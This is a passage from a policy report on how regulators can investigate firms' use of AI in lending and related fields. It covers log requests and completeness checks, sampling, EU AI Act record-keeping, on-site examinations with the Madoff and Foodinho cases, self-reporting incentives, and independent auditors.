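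#### Explaining decisions without the model

Sometimes a regulator can obtain the log but not the model, for example because a foreign supplier holds the model. *Rule of Thumb* (Rawal, Onitiu and colleagues, 2026) describes how to use the recorded inputs and outputs to find which information best predicts a system's decisions. A program gives a score to each piece of information about an applicant, such as an income of £20,000 or two missed payments. It adds the scores and turns the total into a predicted chance of refusal. To set the scores, the program repeatedly hides random pieces of information, so that it learns to predict reasonably well from whatever remains.

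Two popular methods, SHAP and LIME, usually need 500 and 5,000 extra queries to the model, respectively, to explain one decision. The method that Rawal and colleagues propose needs none. It can also use information that the model never received. A regulator could add each applicant's sex to the lender's log and check whether it improved predictions of the model's decisions. If it did, the model might be using something that differs between men and women, such as part-time work. This would justify an investigation but wouldn't prove discrimination, because a factor can predict a decision without causing it.

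### Checking that nothing is missing

A log can look complete while leaving out the cases that matter. The regulator should compare it with records made for other purposes, preferably by someone other than the lender.

Suppose the lender hands over a log of 100,000 chatbot conversations from one year, but the supplier's invoices charge it for 118,000. About 15% of the billed conversations are missing from the log. The lender may have an innocent explanation, such as staff trying out the chatbot or the supplier charging twice for interrupted conversations, but it should be able to show which of the 18,000 each explanation accounts for.

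If 2% of the logged conversations contain unsuitable advice, the rate for all 118,000 could be as low as 1.7%, if none of the missing conversations contain any, or as high as 17%, if all of them do.

The regulator can also use its own covert tests to check whether the log is complete. If testers held 60 conversations with the chatbot during the year and the log contains only 51 of them, 15% of the tests are missing too. With so few tests, the missing share of all conversations could be anywhere from about 8% to 26%. If the log contains all 60, the missing share is probably below 5%, provided the lender did not recognise the testers and take extra care to log their conversations. Officials should get the full log and search it themselves, so that they don't have to tell the lender which accounts are tests.

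For loan decisions, the regulator can check the lender's decision log against the records of credit reference agencies, the companies that keep records of people's borrowing. These agencies record a lender's enquiries about applicants as well as the loans it makes. If an agency has 50,000 enquiries from the lender and the log has 46,000 applications, the lender needs to explain the difference. The regulator can also use the lender's accounts to check approvals, since every loan paid out should match a decision in the log, but not refusals, which involve no payment.

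The FCA checked some of its motor finance figures against credit reference data, though not every lender reports to every agency. It needed these checks because some lenders' records were poor. The FCA asked for agreements from January 2018 to August 2024, but five of the 18 lenders that replied supplied only 2019 to 2022, so it limited the analysis to those four years for every lender to avoid distorting the results. It also removed about 4,400 records with no commission or interest rate. A later version of the data still contained a dealer's base interest rate of −520%, according to the FCA's *Motor Finance Consumer Redress Scheme Technical Annex 1* (2026). Mistakes like these are easy to spot, but a regulator can detect a plausible wrong number only by comparing it with another source.

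#### Who draws the sample

Officials cannot read every file, and the lender should not choose which ones they read. If 10% of a lender's 50,000 files contain a violation, the lender still has 45,000 clean files to show officials.

The regulator should first demand from the lender a list of every case, with only the reference number, date, system version and outcome. Once it has checked that the list is complete, it picks cases at random and asks for everything the lender holds on them. It can pick more of the cases of most interest, such as refusals that staff confirmed within five seconds, as long as it weights the results to correct for this. The deadline should be short, perhaps a week, and the files should show when anyone last edited them. Both make it harder for the lender to repair a bad file before handing it over.

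In the British review of discretionary commissions, an outside statistician designed the sampling, and each of 11 lenders had to provide 299 customer files. If a problem affects 1% of files, a random sample of that size has a 95% chance of including at least one affected file. At 20 minutes a file, one person could read one lender's sample in about 100 hours.

### What the EU's AI Act requires

A regulator can demand only the records that someone has kept. The EU's AI Act requires "high-risk" systems to be able to record events automatically while they run. These systems include software that selects job applicants or assesses people's creditworthiness.

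| Record | Who keeps it | For how long | When authorities can see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic logs | Provider and deployer, each for the logs it controls | At least six months, unless another law sets a different period | The provider must give access after a reasoned request; deployers must cooperate with authorities |
| Technical documentation | Provider | Ten years after the system goes on the market | Full access, where relevant and necessary |
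| Training, validation and testing data | Provider | No separate period | Full access, where relevant and necessary, including remotely |
| Source code | Provider | No separate period | After a reasoned request, if it is necessary to assess compliance and other tests have failed or proved insufficient |

Banks and other financial institutions keep the logs as part of the records that financial law already requires, so they may have to keep them longer.

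These duties were originally due to apply from August 2026. Changes agreed in May 2026 moved the date for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027, as Galdón-Clavell notes. This date covers uses such as hiring and credit scoring. For AI built into products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices, the date is August 2, 2028.

Six months is too short for many investigations. A rejected applicant who takes seven months to suspect discrimination may find that the employer has lawfully deleted the log. The FCA's compensation scheme covers loans made up to 17 years before the FCA collected the data. Lawmakers should require firms to keep logs of refusals for at least as long as the person refused can bring a claim.

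The rules also divide the evidence between two companies. If a lender bought its scoring model, the regulator has to get the overrides and outcomes from the lender, and the training data and source code from the supplier. Many ordinary chatbots do not count as high-risk, so the Act's logging rules don't apply to them.

### Privacy, trade secrets and the burden on firms

A year of chatbot logs can contain details of customers' illnesses, debts and divorces. Most of this is irrelevant to whether the chatbot recommended suitable loans, and a leak from the regulator could do more harm than the chatbot's advice. The regulator should replace names and addresses with codes as early as possible. It still needs to match records from the lender, the supplier and the credit reference agency, so a small separate team can hold the key linking codes to names and addresses. Removing names will not protect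 everyone, because a customer may mention an employer or a rare disease in the conversation.

Trade secrets are a poor reason to withhold a model from the regulator, though they are a good reason to limit who else sees it. To let others check its motor finance analysis, the FCA set up a room in its London office with laptops that had no internet connection, and removed direct identifiers from the data. Users had to sign a confidentiality agreement and could take out only results that did not identify individuals or firms. The FCA approved 53 of 66 applicants, and 29 people from 11 firms used the room. Lenders could test the calculations without seeing who their competitors' customers were. A regulator could use the same arrangement to let an outside expert examine a supplier's model.

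When a regulator keeps data secret, outsiders have to take more of its analysis on trust. The FCA, for example, would not publish how many agreements were in the final version of its main dataset, because the number could have helped outsiders identify a large lender that had supplied some of them.

The burden on firms depends mostly on how the regulator words the request. A request for "all documents about AI" could take a small lender months of work and produce thousands of emails that nobody reads. Asking for a list of reference numbers, and then for 300 complete files, would take much less work and tell the regulator more. A lender that has never kept logs cannot produce them, so the regulator should require it to start logging, then come back after three months.

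Compelled requests are probably the best way to measure how many people an AI deployer's practice affected, as long as the logs exist. A scoring model's log can cover every applicant, while a lender that relies on human judgement may have only a short note in each file. The regulator would need perhaps two analysts for two months to check and study one lender's data, plus the 100 hours for reading files. That is too much work to repeat for every deployer, but one request to a supplier can cover many of them.

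A request works less well when the regulator does not know what to ask for. If nobody at the lender in the first example knew that its call-centre software had a ranking feature, the lender would hand over a complete log for its scoring model and nothing about that feature. A log also will not show that employees copy loan applications into a chatbot on their own phones.

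## Examining the firm and its systems on site

Officials can find out whether employees paste loan applications into a chatbot on their own phones only by watching them work or questioning them. An on-site examination lets officials do both. They can also ask staff to operate the live system, and compare what they see with the policies and logs the firm has sent. Examinations can still miss serious misconduct, as when staff of the US Securities and Exchange Commission examined Bernard Madoff's firm repeatedly without discovering that its investment business was a fraud.

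### How an examination works

Suppose a regulator wants to know whether the lender's employees really review the refusals that its scoring model recommends. An examination would usually go as follows:

1. **Scope.** The team leader writes down what the examination has to settle and what evidence would settle it. "Do employees open the file before they confirm a refusal?" is a question the team can answer, while "review AI governance" is not.
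2. **Advance request.** The team asks for policies, an organisation chart and a list of the past year's refusals, so that it can choose the cases and the people itself.
3. **Interviews.** Managers describe the process first, and then the team speaks to employees without their managers. A manager might say that reviewers take as long as they need, and a reviewer might mention a target of 300 files a day. In a seven-hour day, that leaves 84 seconds a file.
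4. **File sample.** Examiners read a random sample of files to see how often employees followed the rules.
5. **Tracing.** They follow one application through every system and every pair of hands, from the customer's form to the refusal letter. This can reveal steps that no policy mentions, such as an employee retyping the customer's income.
6. **Findings.** The team puts the facts to the lender, which can correct mistakes, and then sends a written report with deadlines.
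7. **Follow-up.** Some months later, officials draw a new sample of files. A rewritten policy would not show that employees had changed what they do.

The scope matters most, because a team that investigates the wrong question can do every later step well and still miss the violation.

### The examinations of Bernard Madoff

Madoff ran a well-known share-dealing firm in New York and managed money for investors, who received statements showing steady profits from shares and options. In December 2008 he confessed that the investment business was a Ponzi scheme, which pays investors with other investors' money.

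*Written Testimony of H. David Kotz* (Kotz, 2009) gives the Senate the findings of an investigation by the SEC's Inspector General. Between 1992 and 2008, the SEC received six substantive complaints about Madoff and knew of two sceptical magazine articles. It carried out three examinations and two investigations related to his investment business, but never checked with an independent third party whether he was trading.

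In 1992 the examiners came close to discovering Madoff's fraud. They wanted records from the Depository Trust Company, which tracks how many shares each firm holds, but got them from Madoff instead.

In May 2003 a hedge fund manager questioned whether Madoff could be trading options in the volumes he claimed. The SEC took more than six months to start an examination. The SEC Office of Inspector General's *Review and Analysis of OCIE Examinations of Bernard L. Madoff Investment Securities* (2009), written by outside consultants, found that the examination plan concentrated on front-running, in which a broker trades just ahead of a customer's large order. The hedge fund manager had not explicitly raised front-running, and some of the examiners had never seen the complaint. The examiners drafted a letter asking the NASD, an industry body that collected trading data, for Madoff's records, but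 they never sent it. They said that reviewing the data would have taken too long.

Meanwhile, another SEC office had found emails at an investment firm that explained step by step why Madoff could not be trading the options. The office began examining Madoff's firm eight months later, without a written plan, and also looked for front-running. Neither office knew the other was examining the firm until Madoff told one of them.

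The examiners noticed contradictions. Madoff claimed to have no advisory clients, then four, then "closer to 15". He also told them the strategy no longer used options, which contradicted the articles and the emails. The examiners asked him to explain and accepted his answers. They had a list of client funds but did not contact any, and one team feared it could be sued if it did.

The SEC did send one request to an outsider. Madoff had named Barclays as the bank that cleared trades for brokers in London, and in May 2005 the SEC asked Barclays for the records. Barclays replied that Madoff's account had no recent transactions, and mentioned that a British affiliate also dealt with a Madoff company. Nobody contacted the affiliate. The examiners later testified that the manager who received the reply had not shown it to them.

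#### What an outside check would have found

The consultants later made the checks that the examiners had not. DTC's records for January 26, 2005 showed that Madoff's firm held 90,200 shares in 14 large companies. Madoff's paperwork for a single client fund showed 35,682,300 shares in the same companies, almost 400 times as many. The consultants also took a sample of the trades on another fund's statements for a few days in March 2005 and compared it with all the trades Madoff's firm had reported to the market. The fund's supposed trades in each stock were between two and 12 times the firm's reported total.

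Unlike the examiners, the consultants knew what they were looking for. Madoff might also have said that the shares were in Europe, where DTC's records would not necessarily show them, but examiners could have checked this with the British affiliate. A 400-fold gap is also far too large to be a clerical error.

During a later investigation, Madoff gave SEC staff his firm's account number at the Depository Trust Company (DTC) and expected them to check the account. He later told the Inspector General, "I thought it was the end, game over." ABA Journal reports that the SEC never called DTC.

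According to Kotz, Madoff also told hesitant investors that the SEC had examined the firm, and the SEC's failure to find fraud encouraged more people to invest. A regulator should therefore state what an examination tested, so that a firm cannot present a narrow check as proof that it did nothing wrong.

The Inspector General made 37 recommendations, and the SEC's examination office agreed with all of them. Examiners would have to tie every suspected violation to a step in their plan, have an unconnected senior official review the plan, and verify a sample of transactions with a third party. Officials need to send verification requests and receive the replies directly, so that they don't rely on the firm to pass on the answers accurately.

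For AI, the nearest equivalent to DTC is often the supplier, which may know which version of a model it ran for the lender and how many requests it handled. The supplier is less independent than DTC because the lender is its customer, so examiners should also confirm some decisions with credit reference agencies and the people who received them.

### Whether to warn the firm

A surprise visit gives a firm no time to tidy its files or coach its staff. How much this matters depends on what the firm could have changed with advance notice. People can cut pollution for a day, for example, and satellite readings showed that American areas had cleaner air on the days when monitors were running.

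The evidence for surprise visits is less encouraging in hospitals. Denmark's accreditation institute, which checks whether hospitals meet quality standards, tried sending its surveyors unannounced. *Evaluating the Impact of Short-Notice Accreditation Assessment on Hospitals’ Patient Safety* (Ehlers et al.) found that unannounced surveys were no better at detecting quality problems than announced ones. The study did not examine whether the possibility of a surprise visit made hospitals more careful all year, which is the other reason for such visits.

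Hospital inspectors have adopted unannounced and short-notice visits without waiting for better evidence. The Joint Commission, the main American accreditation body, introduced unannounced visits in 2006 on the premise that they were the "right thing to do". Australia tried short-notice visits in 2017 and then made them compulsory for all hospitals. Short notice can mean 48 hours.

The Danish result may not apply to AI. A hospital can't train its nurses or replace its equipment in a few days, but a lender can change a chatbot's instructions in a minute and restore them after the visit. It can also tell reviewers to slow down for a week. Old logs and model versions are harder to alter convincingly, especially if the supplier or the regulator already has copies.

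A regulator could measure the effect of advance notice by choosing at random which firms to warn before a visit. Suppose it finds violations at 20 of the 50 firms it visits unannounced and at 10 of the 50 it warns. The difference is 20 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 18. Notice probably helped firms hide violations, but the regulator would need more visits to estimate how much.

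Unannounced visits can waste examiners' time, particularly when they involve AI. For example, only one engineer at a lender may know how to run last year's version of the scoring model, and that engineer may be on holiday. If three examiners wait a day for the engineer to return, the regulator loses three working days.

The regulator can avoid most of this by splitting the visit. Two officials arrive unannounced for a day to copy the current settings and watch employees review refusals. The full team comes by appointment a week or two later, when the engineer is there. If the regulator can make only one visit, it should announce the date but choose the cases and the employees after it arrives.

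### The inspection of Foodinho

On October 1, 2022, a courier working for Foodinho, the Italian arm of the delivery company Glovo, died in a road accident in Florence. Two days later, the courier's account received a message saying it had been deactivated for breaches of the company's terms and conditions. After press reports, the Italian data protection authority opened an inquiry. On its behalf, a specialist unit of Italy's financial police inspected the company over two days in December 2022 and another two in February and March 2023. A third two-day inspection followed in July 2023, after the authority received a report about how the couriers' app handled their data. The authority's decision, Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 13 novembre 2024* (2024), describes in unusual detail what the inspectors did.

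The inspectors had employees operate the live platform in front of them. A head of operations opened the record of a courier who had died. It gave the reason for deactivation as "other" because the list of reasons did not include death. An analyst searched the system and counted 6,369 deactivations and 53,861 blocks in Italy in 2022.

Foodinho blamed human error for the message. An employee had disabled the account by hand to stop anyone else from using it, but told the inspectors that they had not known about the automatic email, which the Spanish parent company managed. The authority concluded that the system was misconfigured, because it sent the same message whenever an account's status changed, whatever the reason. Couriers who could have had their accounts restored therefore received a message that did not indicate this was possible. In an internal chat, a manager had told the employee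 to do "as for the others", which suggested that the company had handled earlier cases the same way.

The company's written account and its employee's account both appear to have been sincere, but neither gave the real cause. The inspectors found it by asking what the system did each time an employee clicked.

#### Checking the explanations

In July 2023 the inspectors asked about a "rating" that the couriers' app used. The company's representatives did not know what it meant. The inspectors looked at the data passing between the app and the company's servers, and then at the database, where they found ratings of couriers in Italy based on customer feedback. The company then said that it used those ratings only in countries with a different business model, and that in Italy the app received a leftover value of 4.5 for every courier.

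The inspectors used an employee's login to send a request to the servers, which returned a value of 4.5. This supported the explanation, but a single response could not show that tens of thousands of couriers all had the same value. The inspectors would have needed to look up a random sample of couriers to check that.

Checking some explanations required counting records. The system's list of reasons for blocking a courier included "Bad rating" and "Many reassignments", but Foodinho said it used neither in Italy. An inspector could test that claim by counting how many of the 53,861 blocks were recorded under those two reasons.

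Findings from the visits also contradicted the company's privacy notices. One notice said that the company tracked couriers' location only during deliveries, but tracking continued when the app was in the background and, until August 2023, even when the courier had not opened it. The notices also denied that the company profiled couriers or made automated decisions about them, but the system calculated an "excellence score" for each courier, and couriers with higher scores could book shifts earlier. In Florence, 45% of the score depended on the number of orders delivered, 33% on customers' ratings, 17% on work at the busiest times and 5% on missed shifts.

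#### Results and limits

Italy's privacy authority fined Foodinho €5 million in November 2024 for unlawfully processing the data of more than 35,000 couriers, according to Eurofound's *Italy privacy authority fines Foodinho 5 million euro for rider data breaches* (2024). The University of Padova Human Rights Centre reports that the company did not contest the corrective measures, chose to pay a reduced fine, and received another 90 days to make the changes. The authority had already fined Foodinho €2.6 million in 2021 after an earlier inspection, so one inspection and fine had not been enough to make the company comply.

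In EDRi's *Italian DPA’s €5M fine against Glovo marks milestone for workers’ rights*, campaigners write that the inquiry confirmed technical findings they had already presented in 2023. They say an analysis of network traffic revealed that the app shared couriers' data with outside companies. Examiners should read such work before they arrive so they know which parts of a system to inspect.

The case also took almost two years from the first visit to the decision, and even then Foodinho had drafted new messages to couriers but was not yet using them. A company can lose or delete a lot of evidence in that time. In a separate court case in January 2026, Foodinho could not produce shift records a judge had requested, because it had begun deleting historical data in May 2025. LaPresse's *Work Glovo in court rider shift data deleted for privacy* (2026) reports that the company said the data no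 longer existed because it had abolished its incentive system, and that the couriers' lawyers called this implausible. Examiners who expect to replay past decisions should copy the records and the model on their first visit.

### Powers to make a firm run its system

The Italian inspectors relied on general powers to demand information and enter databases. Some newer laws explicitly let regulators see a system run. Britain's Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 lets the competition authority, when supervising the most powerful digital companies, require a company to perform a specified demonstration or test. The Online Safety Act 2023 lets Ofcom, the communications regulator, remotely watch an online service's algorithms operate in real time. Neither law covers an ordinary lender's scoring model. Financial regulators would benefit from an equally explicit power, because a lender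 could otherwise argue that a duty to hand over existing records does not require it to run a test that creates new ones.

#### The European Commission

The European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models since August 2, 2026. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) lists powers to demand information, obtain access to models, order corrective measures and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

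Under the European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), the Commission can ask for the same access that the provider's own employees have, including the source code, the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) and the computers that run it. It can set a deadline and a minimum connection speed, so that a provider cannot offer access too slow to use. It can also appoint outside experts, after checking whether they have had contracts with providers in at least the previous 12 months.

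The Commission can also order the provider to switch off any logging that would record what the evaluators do. This deals with the problem of firms recognising their testers, because the provider can't see the evaluators' questions and prepare for them. It also removes a record that others could use to check the evaluators' work, so the evaluators should keep a full record of their own.

These powers are strong on paper, but they are only four months old and there is hardly any record to judge them by. They also do not cover most deployers. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* notes that they apply to providers of general-purpose models, not to deployers of high-risk systems. The lender's chatbot might run on a general-purpose model, but the lender writes the chatbot's instructions and chooses its documents, so evaluating the model alone could not show what the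 chatbot tells borrowers.

#### The American insurance pilot

In the United States, each state regulates its own insurers, and the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC) coordinates the state regulators. In March 2026, regulators in 12 states began piloting the NAIC's AI Systems Evaluation Tool, which is meant to help insurers explain how they govern AI and help regulators understand how insurers use it, according to Coverager's *The NAIC Is Building an AI Evaluation Playbook* (2026).

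The tool has no legal force of its own. NAIC (2025) records a commissioner telling insurers that the association cannot make states take part, and InsuranceNewsNet's *NAIC regulators to pilot an AI evaluation tool for insurer conduct exams* (2025) reports that regulators do not have to use it. But participating states can use their existing power to examine insurers. Mondaq's *What to Do if You Receive a NAIC AI Systems Evaluation Tool* (2026) therefore warns insurers that a state could require them to participate.

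States have used the tool in examinations of insurers' conduct and finances, in financial analyses and in more general inquiries (NAIC, 2026). The type of review matters because an examiner on site can ask an employee to demonstrate a control that the insurer described, which an official who only receives the form cannot do.

The regulators also agreed which companies to include, so the pilot cannot show how insurers in general use AI. Examiners could still learn how far to trust the tool by checking the answers of some insurers chosen at random. The surveys of companies were due to run until the end of September, and a fifth version of the tool was expected to open for comment that month.

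### A one-week examination of a lender

Suppose three examiners, one of them a data scientist, spend a week at the lender examining its scoring model. They have already ordered the lender to preserve its logs and old versions of the model, and have chosen 200 past decisions at random from the full list. They have also asked the supplier which versions it delivered and when.

| Day | What the examiners do | What they compare it with |
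|---|---|---|
| Monday | Copy the live model's version and settings; watch employees review refusals | The lender's documents, the supplier's records and last month's log |
| Tuesday | Replay the 200 past decisions | The scores and outcomes in the log |
| Wednesday | Trace ten decisions from input to outcome | Customers' forms, credit agency records and the letters sent |
| Thursday | Interview employees who override the model, and some who never do | The policy and each employee's record of overrides |
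| Friday | Settle contradictions and put the facts to the lender | Direct replies from the supplier, the credit agency and customers |

#### The version and its settings

The data scientist first checks that the live model is the one in the lender's documents. If the lender holds the model as a file, a standard program can reduce the file to a short code, called a hash, that changes if anyone alters the file in any way. If the live model's hash matches the documented model's, the two models are the same. If the supplier runs the model on its own computers, the examiners have to rely on the supplier's records and on the replay.

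A system's settings deserve as much attention as its model. If a lender's documents give a cut-off score of 600 and the live system uses 620, the lender has been refusing applicants whom its own policy would accept. The system's log would show how many people have scored between 600 and 619 since the lender raised the cut-off.

#### The replay

The examiners replay past decisions on a copy of the live system that cannot contact anyone. Otherwise the replay might send 200 people a second refusal letter, because some systems send messages automatically, as Foodinho's platform did whenever a status changed. The examiners use the version of the system that made the original decision and enter the information recorded at the time, because a customer's credit file will have changed since.

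Examiners can draw a random sample of 200 decisions from a lender's log for the year and run the recorded inputs through the model again. A conventional scoring model should give exactly the same scores. If six of the 200 differ, either the log is wrong, the lender has supplied the wrong version of the model, or someone changed the scores afterwards. If all 200 match, the examiners can be 95% confident that no more than about 1.5% of the year's decisions would fail to match. They still won't know whether the information the model used was true or whether the decisions were fair.

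The examiners can then change one detail in the applications, such as the applicant's sex, and run them again. Covert testers cannot do this with a real credit history. If the model doesn't use the applicant's sex, the examiners can vary something that often differs between men and women, such as part-time work.

An inspector testing a chatbot needs to replay the same question many times because the answers vary. If the chatbot gives bad advice in 20% of its replies to a particular question, 20 replays have about a 99% chance of producing at least one bad answer. If the rate is 5%, the chance falls to 64%. A customer's complaint may therefore be true even if 20 replays all produce good advice.

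#### The ten decisions

Tracing ten decisions takes most of a day because the examiners look at every step. They might choose four refusals, two approvals, two overrides and two cases that led to complaints. For each one, they compare what the customer wrote with what reached the model, what the employee saw on screen and the reason given in the letter. They would then find an income figure that an employee had raised to get a loan approved.

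Ten cases are enough to learn how the process works, but not to measure how often it fails. A fault that affects 1% of decisions has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a random sample of ten. When examiners find a fault, they should search the full log for similar cases.

#### The people who override the model

Examiners should watch reviewers work before interviewing them, because people often describe the official procedure when asked what they do. If reviewers spend 90 seconds on each refusal during the visit, but the log shows a median of three seconds in the month before, the examiners have measured both how little time reviewers normally spend and how much notice of the visit changed their behavior.

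In interviews, examiners should ask about particular cases. "Tell me about the last time you disagreed with the model" is harder to answer by reciting policy than "Do you review each decision carefully?" Examiners should also ask what happens to employees who disagree often. A lender may allow overrides but require a manager's signature and a written report for each one, while agreeing takes one click. Employees who never override the model may know the most about these obstacles.

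Examiners should also give employees a chance to mention tools that are not on the lender's list. Employees are more likely to admit using a chatbot on their own phones if the examiners promise not to pass on their names.

#### What it costs

The examination would take about 35 working days, including two weeks for one examiner to prepare and another two weeks to write the report and check the lender's corrections. That is too much work to repeat at every deployer, so a regulator should use it where complaints, covert tests or logs have raised a question it can answer only by questioning the firm's staff and inspecting its systems, and at a few firms chosen at random.

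Examinations suit AI systems if the team includes someone who can run a model and the lender has kept its old versions. Examiners can then have a scoring model repeat last year's decisions in front of them, which a human loan officer couldn't do. If the lender has kept neither the versions nor the logs, the examiners can still watch the present system and question its users, but they will have to rely on the lender's account of much of what happened before they arrived.

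## Relying on the firm's cooperation and on auditors it pays

When a lender has kept no logs, regulators may have to ask the lender what its AI did last year. They can encourage a truthful answer by offering lower penalties to firms that come forward. A confession can reveal things no inspector would have looked for, such as a fault that an engineer found and quietly fixed. But firms still choose whether to come forward and what to disclose.

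A regulator can also make firms hire outside auditors, but an auditor who depends on a firm for fees has a reason to overlook what the firm wants to hide.

### The case for lower penalties

*Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1991) sets out the economic argument for leniency towards firms that report their own violations. Suppose 40 of 200 lenders break a rule. The regulator examines 20% of lenders at random, always recognises a violation, and fines each violator it finds £1 million. Each violator therefore faces an expected fine of £200,000. If the regulator charges £199,000 to violators that report themselves before it picks which lenders to examine, all 40 do slightly better by reporting.

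| | No discount for reporting | £199,000 fine for reporting |
|---|---|---|
| Lenders examined | 40 | 32 |
| Violators the regulator learns about | 8 | 40 |
| Total fines | £8 million | About £8 million |

The regulator saves eight examinations because it only has to check the 160 lenders that did not report. Breaking the rule costs a lender about as much as before, so the discount should not encourage violations.

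The offer works only if firms that stay silent face a real chance of detection. If the regulator examined 2% of lenders, a violator would expect to lose only £20,000 by staying silent, so it would not pay £199,000 to confess. Waiving the fine for lenders that confess would persuade more of them to do so, but a lender could then break the rule, keep the profit and confess for free.

A lender might also confess to something small to hide something serious. Kaplow and Shavell's solution is to keep examining firms that report, and to examine them more often when they report smaller violations. The chance of an examination should be

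(R − r) / (S − r),

where S is the maximum fine, R is the reporting fine for the worst violation, and r is the reporting fine for the violation the firm admitted. If these are £1 million, £200,000 and £50,000, the chance should be about 16%. A lender that hid the worst violation behind the small one would pay £50,000 and face a 16% chance of paying another £950,000. Its expected cost would be £200,000, the same as for an honest report.

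In the model, the firm knows what it did and pays only the fine if it confesses. In practice, a lender that admits its chatbot misled customers may also have to compensate them. It may decide that it is safer not to test the chatbot, just as some New York employers may have avoided auditing their hiring tools.

### What American companies confessed to

In 1995 the EPA introduced its Audit Policy, which reduces fines for companies that find, report and correct their own environmental violations. The EPA can waive the part of the fine based on the seriousness of the violation, but the company still pays the part based on what it gained by breaking the rules. The policy excludes repeated violations and those that cause serious harm.

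*Big Field, Small Potatoes* (Pfaff, Sanchirico and colleagues, 2002) compared the violations that companies reported under the policy with those the EPA found through ordinary enforcement. Failures to file reports or keep records made up 91.5% of the self-reported violations but only 17% of the others. Before any discount, the average fine was $5,674 in self-reported cases and $17,800 in ordinary cases heard by the EPA's own judges. In one batch of 600 self-reported violations, 511 came from a single telephone company that had not told the authorities about batteries containing acid.

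The design of the discount may explain some of this. If the chance of detection is 20%, reporting a violation saves a company money only if the EPA waives more than 80% of the fine. The EPA can waive nearly the whole fine for failing to file a form, because the company gained little by not filing it. But a company that never installed a costly filter would still have to pay back what it saved. Pfaff and colleagues could not test this explanation because the EPA's data did not separate the part of each fine that recovers the company's savings from the rest.

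An AI deployer would face a similar choice. It could safely report a late filing while keeping quiet about a scoring model that overcharged thousands of customers and earned it millions.

#### Whether companies that report behave better

*Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2008) compares 688 American facilities that had reported their own violations with facilities that had not. The comparison facilities were in the same industries and had the same numbers of inspections, violations and enforcement actions over the previous two years.

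After self-reporting, the facilities had 20% fewer abnormal releases of toxic chemicals, such as leaks from ruptured tanks, than the comparison group. The reduction was 23% among facilities with clean records, but those with recent violations showed no clear improvement. Inspectors also visited the self-reporting facilities 17% less often, though this drop too was clear only for those with clean records.

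This is moderately good evidence that a confession from a firm with a clean record predicts better conduct. It doesn't prove that the policy caused the improvement, because a new manager might have both reported old violations and repaired the tanks. The facilities also reported their own toxic releases, so they could have reported a larger fall than actually occurred. In the published version, Toffel and Short (2011) found that self-reporting firms also improved their compliance with regulations.

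A regulator should not inspect a firm with a bad record less often just because it confessed. In *Virtue or Else*, published in Stanford Social Innovation Review, Short concludes that watching companies is a more effective way to make them keep their promises than warning them.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The Indian state of Gujarat has required yearly audits of its most polluting plants since 1996. Each plant originally chose and paid its own auditor. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees, although a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of plant, cost roughly 40,000. Some auditors were probably inventing readings instead of taking them.

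Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state's pollution regulator to test another arrangement. Their experiment covered 473 plants over two years. About half kept the old system. For the others, the researchers made four changes:

1. They assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
2. They paid every auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees from a central fund.
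3. Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks. The researchers call these repeat visits back-checks.
4. In the second year, they linked auditors' pay to accuracy. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees an audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The researchers also ordered back-checks at some plants in the old system, without telling the auditors that this might happen. Those auditors had reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in smoke, but the back-checks found that 59% did. Seventy-three percent of the auditors' readings were just under the limit, compared with 19% of the back-check readings. Across all pollutants, auditors in the old system falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limit.

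The new system cut these false reports by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported more pollution at plants in the new one, so the improvement did not come simply from using more honest auditors.

The plants also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower in the new system than in the old one, a reduction of 28% according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. The dirtiest plants accounted for the reduction, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. The state seldom imposed its harshest penalties for small breaches, but it threatened to close plants or cut off their power in more than 70% of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit. Accurate audits seem to have changed plants' behavior only where managers expected the regulator to act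 on them.

#### How far the result applies elsewhere

The researchers introduced the changes together, so the experiment cannot show how much each one contributed. Reported pollution rose sharply when the accuracy payments began, which suggests that the payments helped, but the new system had no comparison group without them. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes support one another. A randomly assigned auditor who was paid very little would still have a reason to skip the readings, and a well-paid one could still take a bribe if nobody checked the work.

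A post on the blog gulzar05 (2015) objected that Gujarat's old system was so weak that almost any independent one would have been better. This is a good reason not to expect an 80% improvement elsewhere. But the old system's main weakness is common. In every other audit market Duflo and colleagues knew of, the company hired its own auditor, although the blog describes random assignment of auditors for small public works in some Indian states.

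The researchers tentatively estimated that the new system cost $1,300 per plant and produced benefits of $7,300, mostly from lower pollution. Two years may have been too short for auditors and the people checking them to start colluding. In 2015 Gujarat adopted random assignment statewide. Software now chooses the auditors, and plants pay a fixed price.

### Reviews that British financial firms pay for

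When the FCA has concerns about a financial firm or needs more analysis, it can require an independent review by a "skilled person". According to the FCA's *Skilled person reports 2025/26*, either the FCA or the firm may appoint the reviewer, but the FCA always sets the scope and the firm always pays.

A lender therefore cannot steer the review towards its best-run system. But if the lender appoints the reviewer, it can look for one known for mild findings, and the reviewer may hope to win other work from it. When the FCA appoints the reviewer, the lender loses that choice. This arrangement is closer to the Gujarat experiment, though without random assignment.

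The FCA uses these reviews sparingly. It commissioned seven between April and June 2025 and six in the following quarter (Wiles, 2025, *FCA publishes skilled persons data for Q2 2025*). The FCA's figures list another 11 for the third quarter and four for the fourth. The total of 28 for the year is about one for every 1,400 firms it regulates.

The reviews are also expensive. In reply to an information request, the FCA said three reviews of insurance firms cost £624,784, or about £208,000 each. Such a review would make sense if there were already serious questions about a lender's scoring model, especially if the regulator had no data scientist of its own. At that price, it would be a poor way to search a whole market for problems.

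### Consensual audits of recruitment tools

Between August 2023 and May 2024, Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), audited companies that develop or supply AI tools for finding, screening and selecting job candidates. Each company had agreed to take part.

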